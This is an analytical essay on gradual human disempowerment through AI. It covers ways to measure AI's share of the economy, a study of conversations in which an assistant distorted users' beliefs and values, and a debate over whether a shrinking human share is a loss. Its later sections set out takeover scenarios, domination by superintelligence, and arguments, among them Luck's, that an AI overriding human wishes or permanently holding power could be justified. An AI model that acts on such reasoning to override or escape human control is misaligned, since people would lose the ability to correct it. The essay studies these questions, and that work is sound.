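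The law could settle the question by attributing every AI action to a human principal, a link that Arbel and colleagues call "thin identity". They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could act only with a digital certificate, so courts could trace each action to its owners. This would help courts decide who should pay for damage. But if attribution were used to measure influence, the human share would always be 100%, even if the owners never made a decision.

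### Indicators for a whole society

Official statistics attribute spending to whoever owns the money. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, a sign of how much human wishes drive the economy. Even if AI agents chose everything households bought, that share could stay at 70%.

They therefore propose new indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Most of them have no regular published figures.

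| Proposed indicator | What exists |
|---|---|
| AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No official figure. Statistics offices publish the labour share. |
| Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | No official figure |
| Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | No official figure |
| Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Accounts by industry, but no agreed list of AI-heavy industries |
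| Share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates | No official figure weighted by audience |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems | Surveys and studies of single services |
| Complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can follow them | Can be estimated from published legal texts |
| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | No overall figure |
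| How far voting and other democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | General ratings of democracy, which do not isolate the effect of AI |

Labour's share of income has the longest record. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US GDP for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts only businesses outside farming, reported 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The two figures cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between them doesn't measure a decline. The Bureau's series began falling in the early 2000s, long before AI agents could have caused the decline.

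The labour share understates the human share of income, because people also own the companies that receive the rest. If a law firm replaces a clerk with an AI subscription, the clerk's wage becomes revenue for an AI company. That company spends it on staff, chips and electricity and keeps the remainder as profit, and national accounts record all of this as income from labour or capital. Counted by ownership, the human share of income would be close to 100% even if the labour share fell to zero. To calculate an AI share of GDP, statisticians would have to trace how much of each company's income came from its AI systems.

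In August 2026, Epoch AI calculated that US statistics already miss most of the income that the AI chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, because other companies make its chips. As a result, official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

Figures on agents in use come from surveys, which count users. *One in Five American Workers See Job Tasks Replaced by Automation* reports that 8% of US adults had adopted AI agents, based on a March 2026 survey of 2,000 people. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that half of US adults had used any AI tool in the past week. One user might run a single agent or hundreds, so neither figure gives the number of agents. Adoption may have changed a good deal since March.

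The security company Imperva estimated in its 2025 *Bad Bot Report* that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024, more than humans for the first time in a decade. Imperva sells protection against such programs, so it has an interest in the subject. The automated total includes search engines' crawlers and price-comparison tools, many of which involve no AI. A program that loads the same page a thousand times adds a thousand visits to the total but may influence nothing.

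Delegated spending is even harder to measure. A card payment record identifies the account holder and the shop, but normally has no field for whether a person or an agent chose the item. A bank could add one, but the kettle example shows it would first have to decide what counts as the agent's choice.

### Capacity with the tools

The evidence on what people can do with AI mostly comes from their own reports. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of those who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. In *Work at the Frontier*, a report for OpenAI, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 16.8% of work-related messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks that historically belonged to an occupation other than the user's. The share was 43.5% among messages about tasks specific to some occupation. These messages show what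 people attempt with AI, but not how well the work turns out.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite effect in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about what lives there, press her to put economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

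A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the ratings mostly concern potential for harm, for example when a user asks the assistant to settle every moral question for her. Sharma and colleagues counted harm as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

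The most common kind of severe potential, for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users sent a romantic partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

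The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Severe cases are rare, but 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 for distorted beliefs alone.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so changes in topic can't explain all of the increase. But the users who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute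 the rise to any single cause.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. This is a problem for the second rule for delegated decisions, because the simplest way to find out whether an agent served its user's goals is to ask whether she is satisfied. Ratings fell well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not where they had adopted false beliefs, which people usually don't recognize as false.

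The study covers only one company's assistant, and its main sample comes from a single week. It treats each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regrets following the advice but never returns to say so. A model rated the conversations, and although more than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, one step can separate moderate from severe. Small errors matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the study's 0.076%.

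### Capacity without the tools

The study does not measure lost ability. In the forest example, the person could still write her own comment. Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill does not always disempower people, since those who use satellite navigation have lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. In their view, the loss matters when people need the skill to perceive the world accurately, judge what they value or act on their values.

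In colonoscopy, the skill does affect what a person perceives. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

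The doctors were experienced, so the result is not due to beginners failing to learn. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients to the two periods at random. Once the centres had AI, they may have used it for different kinds of patients, or they may have had a heavier workload in the later months. The study also covers only a few months, which is too short to tell whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice.

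If the fall does reflect lost skill, a doctor's absolute capacity has two values, one with the system running and one without it. The lower value matters during a power cut, after a price rise the hospital can't afford, or whenever a doctor has to judge whether the system has missed something.

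## The case that a smaller share does no harm

Several writers on AI hold that people would lose little or nothing of importance if their share of income and decisions fell towards zero while their abilities kept growing for decades, both with and without AI tools.

In April 2024, Leong (2024) shared on an online forum *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, replied that "disempowerment" covers two very different worlds. In one, humans get less than 1% of world income but enjoy a high standard of living and decent treatment. In the other, AI systems keep them in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett finds the prosperous world acceptable and expects something like it by default. He thinks the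 oppressive world would be much worse, and also less likely. He objected that an argument can show that one of the two will come about and then raise alarm by considering only the oppressive one.

Dung agreed that he could have defined disempowerment more clearly. He said he mainly meant oppression or extinction, which would both be significant, though ethically different. The definition in his paper is broader, since it includes any permanent loss of humanity's ability to determine its own future. He compares humanity in that condition to chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human goals. The comparison also fits chimpanzees that live comfortably in a well-funded sanctuary.

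Barnett's prosperous world does not require unusual assumptions about growth. If the worked example in the first section continued at the same rates, the human share would fall below 1% in year 44. People would then direct 813 units, more than eight times what they started with.

### Gains from trade

Barnett (2020) gave his main reason for optimism in an April 2024 addition to *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, his page of short posts. He expects AI systems with goals unlike ours to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, all within existing institutions. Larger scale and more specialisation raise output, so people who trade with these systems can gain too. Barnett compares the systems to genetically engineered humans, who would eventually outsmart everyone else but, he expects, would still work within the law.

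This shows that a smaller share need not mean a lower standard of living, but it does not show that people will gain. Suppose a publisher pays a translator £100 for work worth £150 to it, then switches to an AI service that charges £10 and costs £2 to run. The publisher gains £90 and the service £8. If the translator's next-best job pays £60, she loses £40, even though every trade was voluntary and the total has grown by £58. Growth makes it possible to compensate her, but somebody has to decide to do it.

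Another forum user later asked Barnett what humans could trade once machines did almost everything better. He answered that they could trade their property, such as land, businesses and financial investments. His case therefore depends on whether a group can live well on what it owns after others have overtaken it. He cites aristocrats and retirees as groups that do.

### The British aristocracy

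Barnett argues that the industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, and that hardly anyone regrets this because individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and most other people gained. He adds that aristocrats had no single class interest in holding back change, since many profited from industry and some became industrialists. The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the same example, asking whether anyone would choose an 18th-century lord's power and the risk of smallpox over less power with electricity, modern medicine and air travel.

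Historians of the British landed class put its fall much later than the industrial revolution. The historian Eric Evans reports that in 1873, about a century after the first factories, 7,000 people out of 32 million owned more than 80% of the land in the United Kingdom. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) begins its account around 1880. The early figures for land and the House of Commons in the table below come from a review of the book in The New York Review of Books. The recent land figure is Guy Shrubsole's estimate, as given in The Land Is Ours' *New Book*, and the wealth figures come from an article in The Conversation.

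| | Around 1870–1910 | Low point | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land in England owned by aristocracy and gentry | 56% | No reliable series | About 30% |
| Members of the Commons from landed families | 394 of 652 | Barely a tenth, between the wars | Very few |
| Average wealth of a hereditary peer at death, in recent prices | Over £20 million | About £5 million, after the Second World War | Nearly £15 million |

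The review names two main causes of the landed class's decline. Cheap wheat from the North American prairies reached Britain in the late 1870s, and land values collapsed. The Liberals won the election of 1906, and the House of Lords wrecked much of their legislation. In 1909, the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed to tax high incomes and land to pay for warships and pensions for the poor. The Lords rejected his budget, and in 1911 Parliament took away their power to block laws. So the landed class kept its hold on government while industry made other people rich, until an elected majority ended it.

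*House of Lords Act 1999* recounts that 667 hereditary peers lost their seats in November 1999 and 92 kept theirs. According to the House of Lords Library, 85 were still sitting in March 2026, and the hereditary right to a seat, the last formal remnant of hereditary peers' power, ended on 29 April. The government gave 29 of them life peerages, so about a third of the group stayed on.

The best evidence on money separates absolute from relative loss, much as the debate about AI requires. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, collected probate values, which record personal wealth at death, for 3,074 hereditary peers. They adjusted each estate for retail prices, and a fall in this measure means that peers became poorer. They separately scaled each estate to national income per person, and a fall in that measure may mean only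 that peers' wealth grew more slowly than the economy.

Peers' estates began to shrink on both the absolute and relative measures after the First World War. The sharpest drop was among peers who inherited from 1920, when the top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20% to 40%. At that point the average estate fell by nearly £10 million in 2018 prices and by £57 million on the relative measure. An earlier article from the same research, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), found that peers' estates have since returned to Victorian levels in real terms but not in relative terms.

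This partly supports Barnett. The average peer stayed within the richest 1% of the population, and the median peer died a millionaire in every period, in 2018 money. Today's peers match their Victorian ancestors' real wealth and have better medicine. But the class first lost a large part of its wealth in absolute terms, which its remaining influence could not prevent, and the recovery took most of a century. The heaviest taxes came after the Lords had lost their veto, which suggests that the peers' smaller share of political power helped cause the loss. Bond and Morton's data cannot prove this, because governments in many countries taxed the rich more heavily after the war, and peers' fortunes moved with those of other rich people. Part of the measured fall also reflects tax avoidance, since probate values leave out wealth in trusts.

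Averages also hide the losers. Reviewing Cannadine in the London Review of Books, the historian Lawrence Stone wrote that the small squires were mostly ruined, financially and politically, by the 1920s, while a few dukes still live much as their ancestors did but have no political influence. Stone also complained that the book has almost no statistics on land sales, so nobody can tell how many families lost everything. Bond and Morton studied peers, who were the top of the landed class, so we can learn little about the squires from their figures.

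Anyone who reasons from the British peerage to humanity has also picked one of the better outcomes. Irish landlords lost most of their estates, many through state-financed sales. In the Russian revolution, landowners lost their property and often their lives. In the exchange beneath Leong's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued against Barnett that people who consume a great deal and produce little have often been dispossessed or died as a result, and he gave landlords after communist takeovers as an example.

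The gentle outcome for the aristocracy depended on who replaced it. The new voters and ministers were human beings who owned homes, fell ill and grew old, so aristocrats could also use the property laws they wrote and the hospitals they built for themselves. AI systems would not need hospitals, so people could not count on benefiting from what the systems built for their own use. Aristocrats also joined the new elite. Eight leading families married into the Baring banking family, and by 1920 more than forty peers sat on company boards. Barnett suggests that people could likewise join the AIs by uploading their minds to computers, but nobody knows how to do this.

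Barnett's other reason, that most people gained, raises a different problem when applied to AI. Those gains came as power passed from some humans to others, so the human share stayed at 100%. For machines' gains to count in the same way, their interests must matter morally, which needs a separate argument.

### Retirement

Retirees are a more familiar example of people who live well without producing anything. A retiree who has £400,000 and spends only its 4% annual return has £16,000 a year for life. If national income doubles, her share of it halves, but she can still buy as much as before if prices don't change.

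In a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared living in an age of far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care much more about whether the inhabitants are law-abiding enough to respect their property than about what the inhabitants want from life. Hanson took this further in a scenario he outlined for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in which "ems", software copies of particular human brains, do all the work. All humans quickly have to retire, but as a group they are rich and grow richer fast. The ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while.

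In the same scenario, the age of ems may last only a year or two, and Hanson says he doesn't know what comes next. Most ems run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so they go through centuries of history in an ordinary year. A person who retired at 60 would need her property rights to survive many such upheavals. The word "collectively" also matters, because a group can be rich while many of its members own nothing. People without property could live like retirees only if somebody gave them an income.

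Real retirees also have considerable power. Literary Hub's *How to Put an End to Problem of American Gerontocracy* argues that older Americans hoard power. Retirees vote, and the workers who pay for state pensions expect to draw them one day. Retirees' comfort is therefore weak evidence of how a group would fare after losing its influence for good.

AI systems will never grow into elderly humans, but better models may make them obsolete. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems that relied on property rights would have reason to leave human property alone. That would give them a motive something like the young worker's, if the law treated human and AI owners alike.

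### People who have little influence already

In November 2025, Millidge accepted that AI systems could gradually take over the economy until humanity was at their mercy, but he argued that almost every individual already lives at the mercy of others. His argument does not depend on a historical parallel.

Millidge's example is a median person in the world today. If she left her job, someone much like her would take it. Her shopping does not affect prices, and she can lose her home in a recession she did nothing to cause. Her vote almost never decides an election, and when it does, the winner may ignore the promises that won it. Algorithms she does not understand choose much of what she watches. Nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones or social media. Millidge observes that she is still reasonably happy, because she finds meaning in family, friends and hobbies and has no wish to steer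 civilisation. He asks why it should matter to her whether the scientists, bankers and officials who shape her life are people or machines. AI officials might even govern better, since human governments often serve the median person badly.

Millidge states that the argument holds only if people still receive some of the economy's output, from property they own or from redistribution. He also concedes that the takeover would be "certainly very bad" for a unified humanity, though he thinks few individuals would feel the difference.

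Whether one can grant both points depends on how individual influence adds up. Suppose a woman votes alongside a million others. On the Banzhaf index, which treats every combination of votes as equally likely, her vote decides the result in about one in 1,250 elections. If one AI system then gains 1.1 million votes, her chance falls to zero. Her own loss is tiny, as Millidge says, but the million and one human voters together used to decide every election and now decide none. Adding up their individual losses misses most of this collective loss, because each person's small chance of deciding the result was part of the group's complete control over it.

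The history of the aristocracy is also evidence against Millidge's argument. Nearly every voter in the elections of 1906 and 1910 had as little personal influence as his median person. Together, these voters put the Liberals in office and kept them there. With the votes of smaller parties, the Liberal government broke the power of the House of Lords and taxed the rich to pay for pensions. Any party that won an election had to take account of such voters. A government of AI systems that did not depend on human votes, work or taxes could ignore the whole electorate as safely as it could ignore one voter.

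Millidge notes that poor people in rich countries now get far better food, housing and healthcare than their 18th-century counterparts did. He says they do not pay for this with returns on 18th-century investments, but receive it essentially through the charity of a much richer society. If it was charity, a rich AI society might be equally generous. But some of this support began with pensions that ministers enacted after winning working men's votes. To the extent that the poor obtained these benefits through political power, their history is a reason to worry about losing that power.

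Millidge's argument about what people value is stronger. Someone who cares only about her family, friends and garden may lose nothing she would miss, provided that the benefits keep coming. But his argument supports indifference to who is in charge only for people who can be confident of being well treated, and it doesn't show how they could secure that treatment.

### Whether AI systems' gains count

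Barnett has a further argument that would apply even if humans were harmed. It rests on a cosmopolitan ethic, which gives weight to all moral patients (beings whose interests matter), whatever their group or species. If AI systems are moral patients, a fall in the human share gives more influence to others who have a claim to it.

Many theories hold that consciousness arises from physical processes, and Barnett expects AI systems to be conscious if such a theory is right. He also thinks they will probably share many of our social and moral concepts, because developers train them on human writing. He sees no impartial ground for preferring human values to AI values, and would accept AI systems having some control of the future, just as he accepts this for human children who disagree with him.

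In a February 2024 post, he explained what this means for total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The theory favours large populations of beings with good lives and has no built-in preference for humans, so an enormous AI population could be better than a small human one, even if the humans were rich. He added that AI systems might matter even without consciousness on a variant that counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences.

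If only the sum of wellbeing mattered, it would also justify outcomes Barnett does not want. Suppose 8 billion people each have a wellbeing of 10, for a total of 80 billion. In an oppressive future, each person falls to 2, but 20 billion AI minds have 5 each. The total rises to 116 billion, so by this measure the oppressive future is better than the present. Barnett avoids this conclusion by requiring that AI systems gain influence peacefully and lawfully, and by giving extra weight to people alive now. He has written that he would probably not cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. These commitments separate his prosperous world from his oppressive one, but they do not follow from the cosmopolitan argument.

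There is also no agreed test for consciousness in machines. If AI systems have no experiences, and only experiences matter, then in a world where they hold 99% of all income, much of what is produced benefits only the people living on the remaining 1%. If they do have experiences, their lives could go well or badly, and a growing AI share would be welcome only to the extent that they went well. The comparison with children is also imperfect, because parents lose influence to children whom they have raised over many years and who will themselves grow old, whereas AI systems could multiply within months and need never retire.

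Emre Kaplan, another contributor to the forum, replied to Barnett that AI minds may matter but objected to rushing. He argued that changes from AI will very likely be irreversible, so more time to study them is highly valuable. In his view, raising the chance of an excellent future by two percentage points matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett answered that, by the same reasoning, people should have delayed the industrial revolution. A third contributor, Michael_PJ, was willing to accept that. He wrote that the industrial revolution went well overall, but that people could not have known this in advance and might still have been right to be cautious.

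## The case that a smaller share is itself a loss

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relative disempowerment can be harmful even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people would suffer an enormous loss if they could no longer direct resources to ends they had chosen. They follow the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On that definition, a catastrophe need not kill or impoverish anyone. People could live in comfort forever and still have lost most of their potential, if they could never again do most of what was once open to them.

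*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such a future, in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The 9% share that humans hold in year 30 of the worked case could therefore be a catastrophe or a temporary low point, depending on whether they could recover.

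People may also have a practical reason to care about their share, since a group with a small share may be unable to defend what it owns. But the argument from lost potential would apply even if human property were perfectly secure.

### Compared with what?

The size of the loss depends on the baseline. In year 30 of the worked case, humans direct 411 of about 4,450 units, more than four times the 95 they started with. But if their share had stayed at 95%, they would direct 4,227 units, and 411 is about 10% of that. The argument from lost potential uses this second comparison.

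An obvious objection is that the 4,227 units may never have been available. Most of the growth came from AI systems that earned, spent and invested on their own judgement. If people had kept control of 95% of everything, the total might have stayed much smaller. A fairer baseline is what people would have directed in a world that restricted AI systems enough to preserve the 95% share. That depends on how fast such a world would have grown:

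| Yearly growth if humans keep 95% | Total in year 30 | Humans direct | 411 units as a percentage of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 181 | 172 | 239% |
| 5% | 432 | 411 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,745 | 1,658 | 25% |
| About 13.5%, as in the worked case | 4,450 | 4,227 | 10% |

People lose resources through the handover only if the restricted world would have grown by more than 5% a year, the rate at which the human part grows in the worked case. Nobody knows whether it would. An economy that used AI tools under close human direction might grow much faster than any economy has so far, or the need to consult people might slow it down.

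The tax in the first section, a policy between these extremes, left people with about 815 units. If a government could have levied it without slowing growth, people who end with 411 units have given up at least 404, whatever one thinks of the 4,227.

Some definitions of disempowerment include a baseline. Bales defines disenfranchisement as the loss of influence that humans would otherwise have had, so measuring it requires estimating how much influence they would have had. In Oberman's loss index, the baseline is the person without assistance, with her original goals. If the adviser changes her goals, she may have lost a lot by her original goals without feeling any loss.

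A baseline for control is even harder to find. A critic who uses complete human control as the baseline starts from something people have never had, because humanity has never acted as a single agent. In a liberal democracy today, even a majority that wants a particular company to switch off a data centre can't be sure of getting its way, because laws and courts protect the company.

### Values that are soon satisfied

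People who agree on the baseline can still disagree about how much has been lost, because they want resources for different things. Someone who wants good health, a comfortable home and time with her family gains little from resources beyond a certain amount. Other values have no such limit. For a total utilitarian, for example, twice the resources could support about twice as many happy lives.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of an essay about how good the future could be, calls a moral view unbounded if it sets no upper limit on attainable value. A bounded view sets a maximum. For example, it might give x units of resources a score of x / (x + 10), so that ten units take a person halfway to the maximum of 1 and no amount takes her past it. An unbounded view might give them a score of x.

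| Units that humans direct | Bounded value, as a percentage of its maximum | Unbounded value, as a percentage of its score at 4,227 units |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90% | 2% |
| 411 | 98% | 10% |
| 4,227 | 99.8% | 100% |

Having 411 units instead of 4,227 is a loss of about two percentage points for the person with the bounded value, but a loss of nine-tenths for the person with the unbounded value. This difference could explain much of the disagreement between Barnett or Millidge on one side and Kulveit and colleagues on the other, even if they agreed on every forecast.

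Unbounded values also depend on absolute resources, since 411 units are worth 4.3 times as much as 95. They track the share only when the total is the same in both futures. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to think the total will be the same in the long run. It argues that a superintelligence is limited by the available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe, and that the quantity of goods and services is the wrong measure. If those limits fix the total, a person who wants ever more of something good can get more only through a larger share.

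The two kinds of value also justify different risks. Suppose humanity could have 411 units for certain, or a 20% chance of 4,227 units and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 845 units, so someone with the unbounded value should take it. Under the bounded value, the certain 411 units score 0.98 and the gamble scores 0.20, so someone with that value should refuse. A total utilitarian might therefore accept a serious risk of poverty to keep the human share high, which most parents of young children would probably think reckless.

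However, a limit makes the share unimportant only if a small amount is enough to get close to it. If the 10 in the formula were 10,000, then 411 units would give 4% of the maximum and 4,227 units would give 30%, so having the smaller amount would again be a large loss. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series *Better Futures* by MacAskill (2025), argues that it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible moral view on which a nearly ideal future is easy to reach, even among bounded views. Someone content with her own life may still hold a moral view on which a nearly ideal future requires much more than contentment.

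An unbounded value also doesn't require humans to direct the resources. A total utilitarian would lose little if the AI systems used their 4,039 units to create lives that went well. For her, the human share matters only as a safeguard against the AI systems using the rest badly.

### Steering

Other people care about who decides as well as what happens. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America concerns the loss of a say in decisions. Indigenous artists have gained tools and audiences, but they have little influence over where the wider culture goes. A singer may have more listeners than any of her ancestors had, but she can't do much about which language her grandchildren will need to find work.

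The comparison is weaker evidence than it first seems, because Indigenous peoples' losses went far beyond a smaller share. Disease, war and forced removal took lives and land, and governments sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. These were absolute losses, so they can't show how bad a purely relative loss would be.

Suppose a valley has 50,000 voters in a country of one million voters. Over a century, the country grows to 50 million voters through immigration, while the valley still has 50,000 and becomes richer, healthier and more creative. Its share of the vote falls from 5% to 0.1%. Nobody has taken anything from the valley, but its people no longer have any real influence on the country's schools, foreign policy or laws about rivers.

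How much they have lost depends a good deal on the constitution. If the valley has its own council, with secure powers over its land, schools and courts, its people can still steer most of what affects them daily. Indigenous nations in the United States and Canada have some powers of this kind. In a similar case from Bales, humans flourish on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. A group with a small share of influence over the whole can still fully control its own part, as long as the larger society respects the boundary.

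The principle behind this is subsidiarity, the idea in political theory that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them effectively. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes two reasons for it from the political theorist Andreas Follesdal. The first is effectiveness, and the second is that communities have an interest in governing themselves, even when a higher authority would do it better. Someone who accepts the second reason will count the loss of steering as a loss even if AI systems govern well. Rost adds that the first reason would no longer protect local government if an AI system were better than any human institution at every task, because there would always be a case for giving it another one.

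### Living at another's discretion

Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, which Oberman connects with the worst-case measure of power, gives a reason to object to a powerful ruler who does no harm. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a master has the legal right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he is well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes, these slaves are largely free. Republicans such as Pettit reject that conclusion because the master could start whipping them tomorrow. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traced the idea to Rome, where having even a kind master, a *dominus*, made a person unfree.

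*Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's definition of domination, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make.

In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to a benevolent superintelligent AI. Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) sets out Sparrow's argument. Such a system could interfere in human choices, and people would have no reliable control over whether it did. Its benevolence wouldn't change this, because it would still have a dictator's power. Consulting people before acting, as good governments do, wouldn't solve the problem either, because citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort but could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow concludes that people would be like pets with kind owners and should not want such an AI to exist.

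Bales thinks there is a strong case for expecting domination in this sense if AI systems become capable and numerous enough and control military and economic systems. The one exception he allows is that some AI systems might care about people and build institutions that limit what any system can do to them. He takes no position on whether unused power is as bad as Pettit and Sparrow believe.

A falling share leads to domination when it takes away people's means of contesting what others do to them, but a small share alone is not enough. A shop assistant owns a tiny fraction of what a billionaire owns, but the billionaire doesn't dominate her if she can take him to court and win.

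Rost argues that with a superintelligence, people would lose those means even if their legal rights stayed the same. To contest a decision, citizens must be able to tell when it is arbitrary. A legislature can give power to a central bank because it can watch what the bank does, judge the results and take the power back. It is doubtful that a legislature could do any of this with a system that understands people far better than they understand it. Rost assesses a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six conditions that independent public bodies usually have to meet, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutional design might fix two of these, which concern limits on the authority's scope and its resilience under stress. Rost sees no such remedy for the other two, which are that citizens could not follow the authority's reasons and could not escape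 domination by it.

Luck replies that Sparrow's argument also implies that people should want God not to exist, since God, on most conceptions, could interfere in anyone's choices and people could neither control nor remove God. Many admirers of Pettit would be reluctant to accept this. Luck avoids the conclusion by denying that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a humanity that grows decadent on AI-made technology and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. If its AI can never act against human interests, humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life, but an AI that can act against them stops the attack. Luck considers the second future better, even though the AI in it dominates people.

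The example shows that domination is sometimes justified, but Luck accepts that it still leaves people in the second future less free. He also compares the AI with parents, who rightly have power over their children, but notes that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up and leave their parents' control, whereas nothing in Luck's story ends the AI's power. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold this power.

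### Handing decisions to aligned AI

All these arguments depend on the premise that people lose control when AI systems make more of the decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes this for aligned AI, meaning systems that reliably pursue what the people they serve want. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better on all these counts. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Davidson judges control by whether the decisions are good for people, or are the ones people would have wanted. By that standard, handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and refusing could be a grave mistake.

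Suppose a town council decides 100 questions a year, and 60 of its decisions are what the residents would want if they fully understood the issues. An aligned AI system would make 95 such decisions. If the residents hand the council's work to the system, they decide nothing, but the decisions match their informed wishes much more often. Scoring delegated decisions by whose goals they served would show a gain for the residents, while scoring them by who could have reversed them would show a loss unless the residents kept the right to dismiss the system.

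The right to dismiss the system could be valuable even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that the system permanently drops to 40 right answers. If residents can't dismiss it, they can expect about 70 right decisions in year 30, still more than the council's 60. If the chance is 5% a year, they can expect only about 52. If they can dismiss it, they could go back to 60 as soon as they noticed the change. A permanent handover therefore requires much more confidence in the system than a reversible one.

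Sharma and colleagues support part of Davidson's view as it applies to how people use AI today. They hold that deferring to an AI system disempowers people only when it distorts their beliefs, values or actions.

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments by asking whom the AI systems would be aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose, and no human will have real power. If the systems serve particular people, such as a president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship. Kulveit gives the British tax authority as an example of power that survives only in name. Its predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects revenue for His Majesty, but he now has very little say.

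Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers with these examples in mind. On this view, the history of monarchy fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual loss of influence. Davidson asked why officials would not see the change coming and adjust the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

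Davidson thinks that if alignment works, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that every human losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, the human share of power is a poor warning sign, because it could stay near 100% while almost everyone lost their own part of it.

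Another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that people could also give power away knowingly. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and influence in exchange for letting an AI take over his domain afterward. Anyone who makes such a deal gains an advantage in the meantime, which pressures rivals to do the same.

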